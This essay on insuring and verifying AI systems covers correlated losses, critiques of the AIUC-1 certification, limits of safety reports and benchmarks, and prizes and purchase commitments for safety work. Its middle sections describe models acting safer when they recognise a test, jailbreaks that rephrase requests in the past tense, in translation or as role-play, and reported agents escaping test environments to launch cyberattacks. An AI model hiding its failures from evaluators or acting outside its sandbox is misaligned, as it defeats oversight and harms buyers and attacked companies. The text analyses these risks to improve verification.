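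Insurers also worry about many customers having losses at once. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, considers the potential for very large losses and insurers' lack of information among the biggest obstacles to insuring generative AI. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a $25 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about one claim a year. If all the firms depend on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer may pay nothing for centuries and then owe $25 billion. The average cost is the same, but an ordinary insurer could not survive the $25 billion loss. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* reports the same concern about firms that share a few models and suppliers.

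### A certificate from the company that sells the policy

Certification could give insurers some of the information they lack. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages AI, so a well-run company can hold the certificate and still sell a weak product. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers AI agents themselves. It has more than 50 requirements, with an annual audit and quarterly technical tests.

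*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, finds several weaknesses in the certification. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which product, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to companies that hold it. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

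AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and how soon claims arrive. An insurer that collects premiums today for rare failures years from now could be lenient for a long time before it noticed the cost. Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking which version and tools the audit covered and requesting the latest quarterly results.

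### What safety reports reveal about general-purpose models

A hospital can at least define a missed tumour, but the buyer of a general-purpose model has to ask about many kinds of harm, and usually starts with the developer's own safety report. Kaur reviewed nine such reports and found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the reports gave the information needed to correct for test questions that are related to one another.

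The meaning of a safety figure can depend on what was counted. Anthropic reported that its 2023 model Claude 2 gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A buyer would need that number to judge how often the model answers such prompts harmfully.

Public test sets are only large enough to detect common failures. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, shows that the failure rate on such requests is below 0.57%. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520. The test questions also differ from what users ordinarily ask. When Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries, the test questions resembled each other more than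 three times as closely as they resembled the queries. They may be closer to what attackers write, but this comparison can't establish that.

Skilled attackers can provide better evidence of safety than a longer list of questions. Suppose an outside team's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. In Kaur's calculation, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 questions to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. An attack that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones is much less informative, even though it succeeds just as often against unsafe models. To measure these rates, the team must test its attack on models whose weaknesses it already knows, and developers rarely publish the results of such tests.

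Outside teams also depend on developers for access. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that evaluators' access is already significantly limited and that stricter security will make it harder to get. A developer could give testers only a few days or a restricted version, then advertise that outsiders had tested the model. A buyer therefore needs to know what the testers were able to do as well as what they found.

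### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like evaluations, and a capable model can learn to tell those situations from ordinary use. Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test cases. It would then fail one test case in 100,000 and have a 74% chance of passing 30,000 in a row. A buyer who saw no failures in those 30,000 cases would conclude that the failure rate was below one in 10,000, when the rate in real use is one in 1,000. Running more cases of the same kind would not correct the error, because the model would still recognise most of them as tests.

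A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in one form may comply when the user puts it in the past tense, translates it or presents it as role-play. Testing the model only with requests in familiar forms would make it look safer than it is.

Agents add another difficulty because they can act outside the test. Saini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which agents escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without instruction. Buyers learn more about possible harm from these disclosures than they would from a high benchmark score. If a buyer cancelled a contract after every disclosure, it would probably receive fewer of them.

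Buyers can verify safety better by testing a model on copies of their own recent requests, which give it fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented exam does. They can also recheck random samples of real work, including an agent's actions as well as its final answers. This doesn't help when even one case of a harm would be unacceptable. For those harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop relying on clean test results and present other evidence. Limits on what a model can access could be such evidence. For example, if a buyer can check that an agent has no access to a payment system, the buyer doesn't have to predict how it would behave there.

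### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

A funder can also pay for a solution that doesn't exist yet. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in AI safety, to make this work as lucrative as improving capabilities. Prizes have some precedent. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 examples in technology and science. Sponsors had awarded 12 in full, after a median of three years, and one in part. Two had gone unclaimed and three were still open. These examples were selected for a paper that supports prizes, so they don't show a typical success rate.

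Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily verify a solution. Hardware is a good candidate because a sponsor could specify a device that stops a data centre from training AI models but still lets it run them, then test whether the device works. Another prize could go to a system that uses a weak model to catch a stronger model's malicious actions, with a required detection rate and a limit on computing power. Delaney doubts that anyone could write precise winning conditions for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

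Vague prize conditions encourage entries that meet the wording but miss the purpose, as in the multitasking problem. An expert panel could judge entries instead, but competitors might then work on impressing the panel. Prizes also discourage teams from sharing early results, and they pay too late for researchers without savings. The Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight paid $10 million, while its 26 teams together spent more than $100 million. Smaller awards for partial results, on condition that the winners publish them, would reduce both the secrecy and the wait for payment.

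An advance purchase commitment pays for use instead of invention. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided the vaccines met set standards. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them. But in 2007 the technology was already well advanced, and regulators already knew how to test a vaccine.

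A group of hospitals could promise an extra $10 a scan, up to $50 million in total, on the first five million scans by any AI tool that passes their hidden tests. A developer that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning all of this business expects $20 million, so it would spend the $15 million needed to make its tool robust enough. If it also sees a 50% chance that the hospitals will change the test or withdraw, it expects only $10 million and would not go ahead. The hospitals would therefore have to put the money in a separate account and fix the rules in advance. But a test written in 2026 may leave out the failures that matter most when the first tool qualifies, so the hospitals could keep the pass mark and the price fixed while an independent body replaced the test cases each year.
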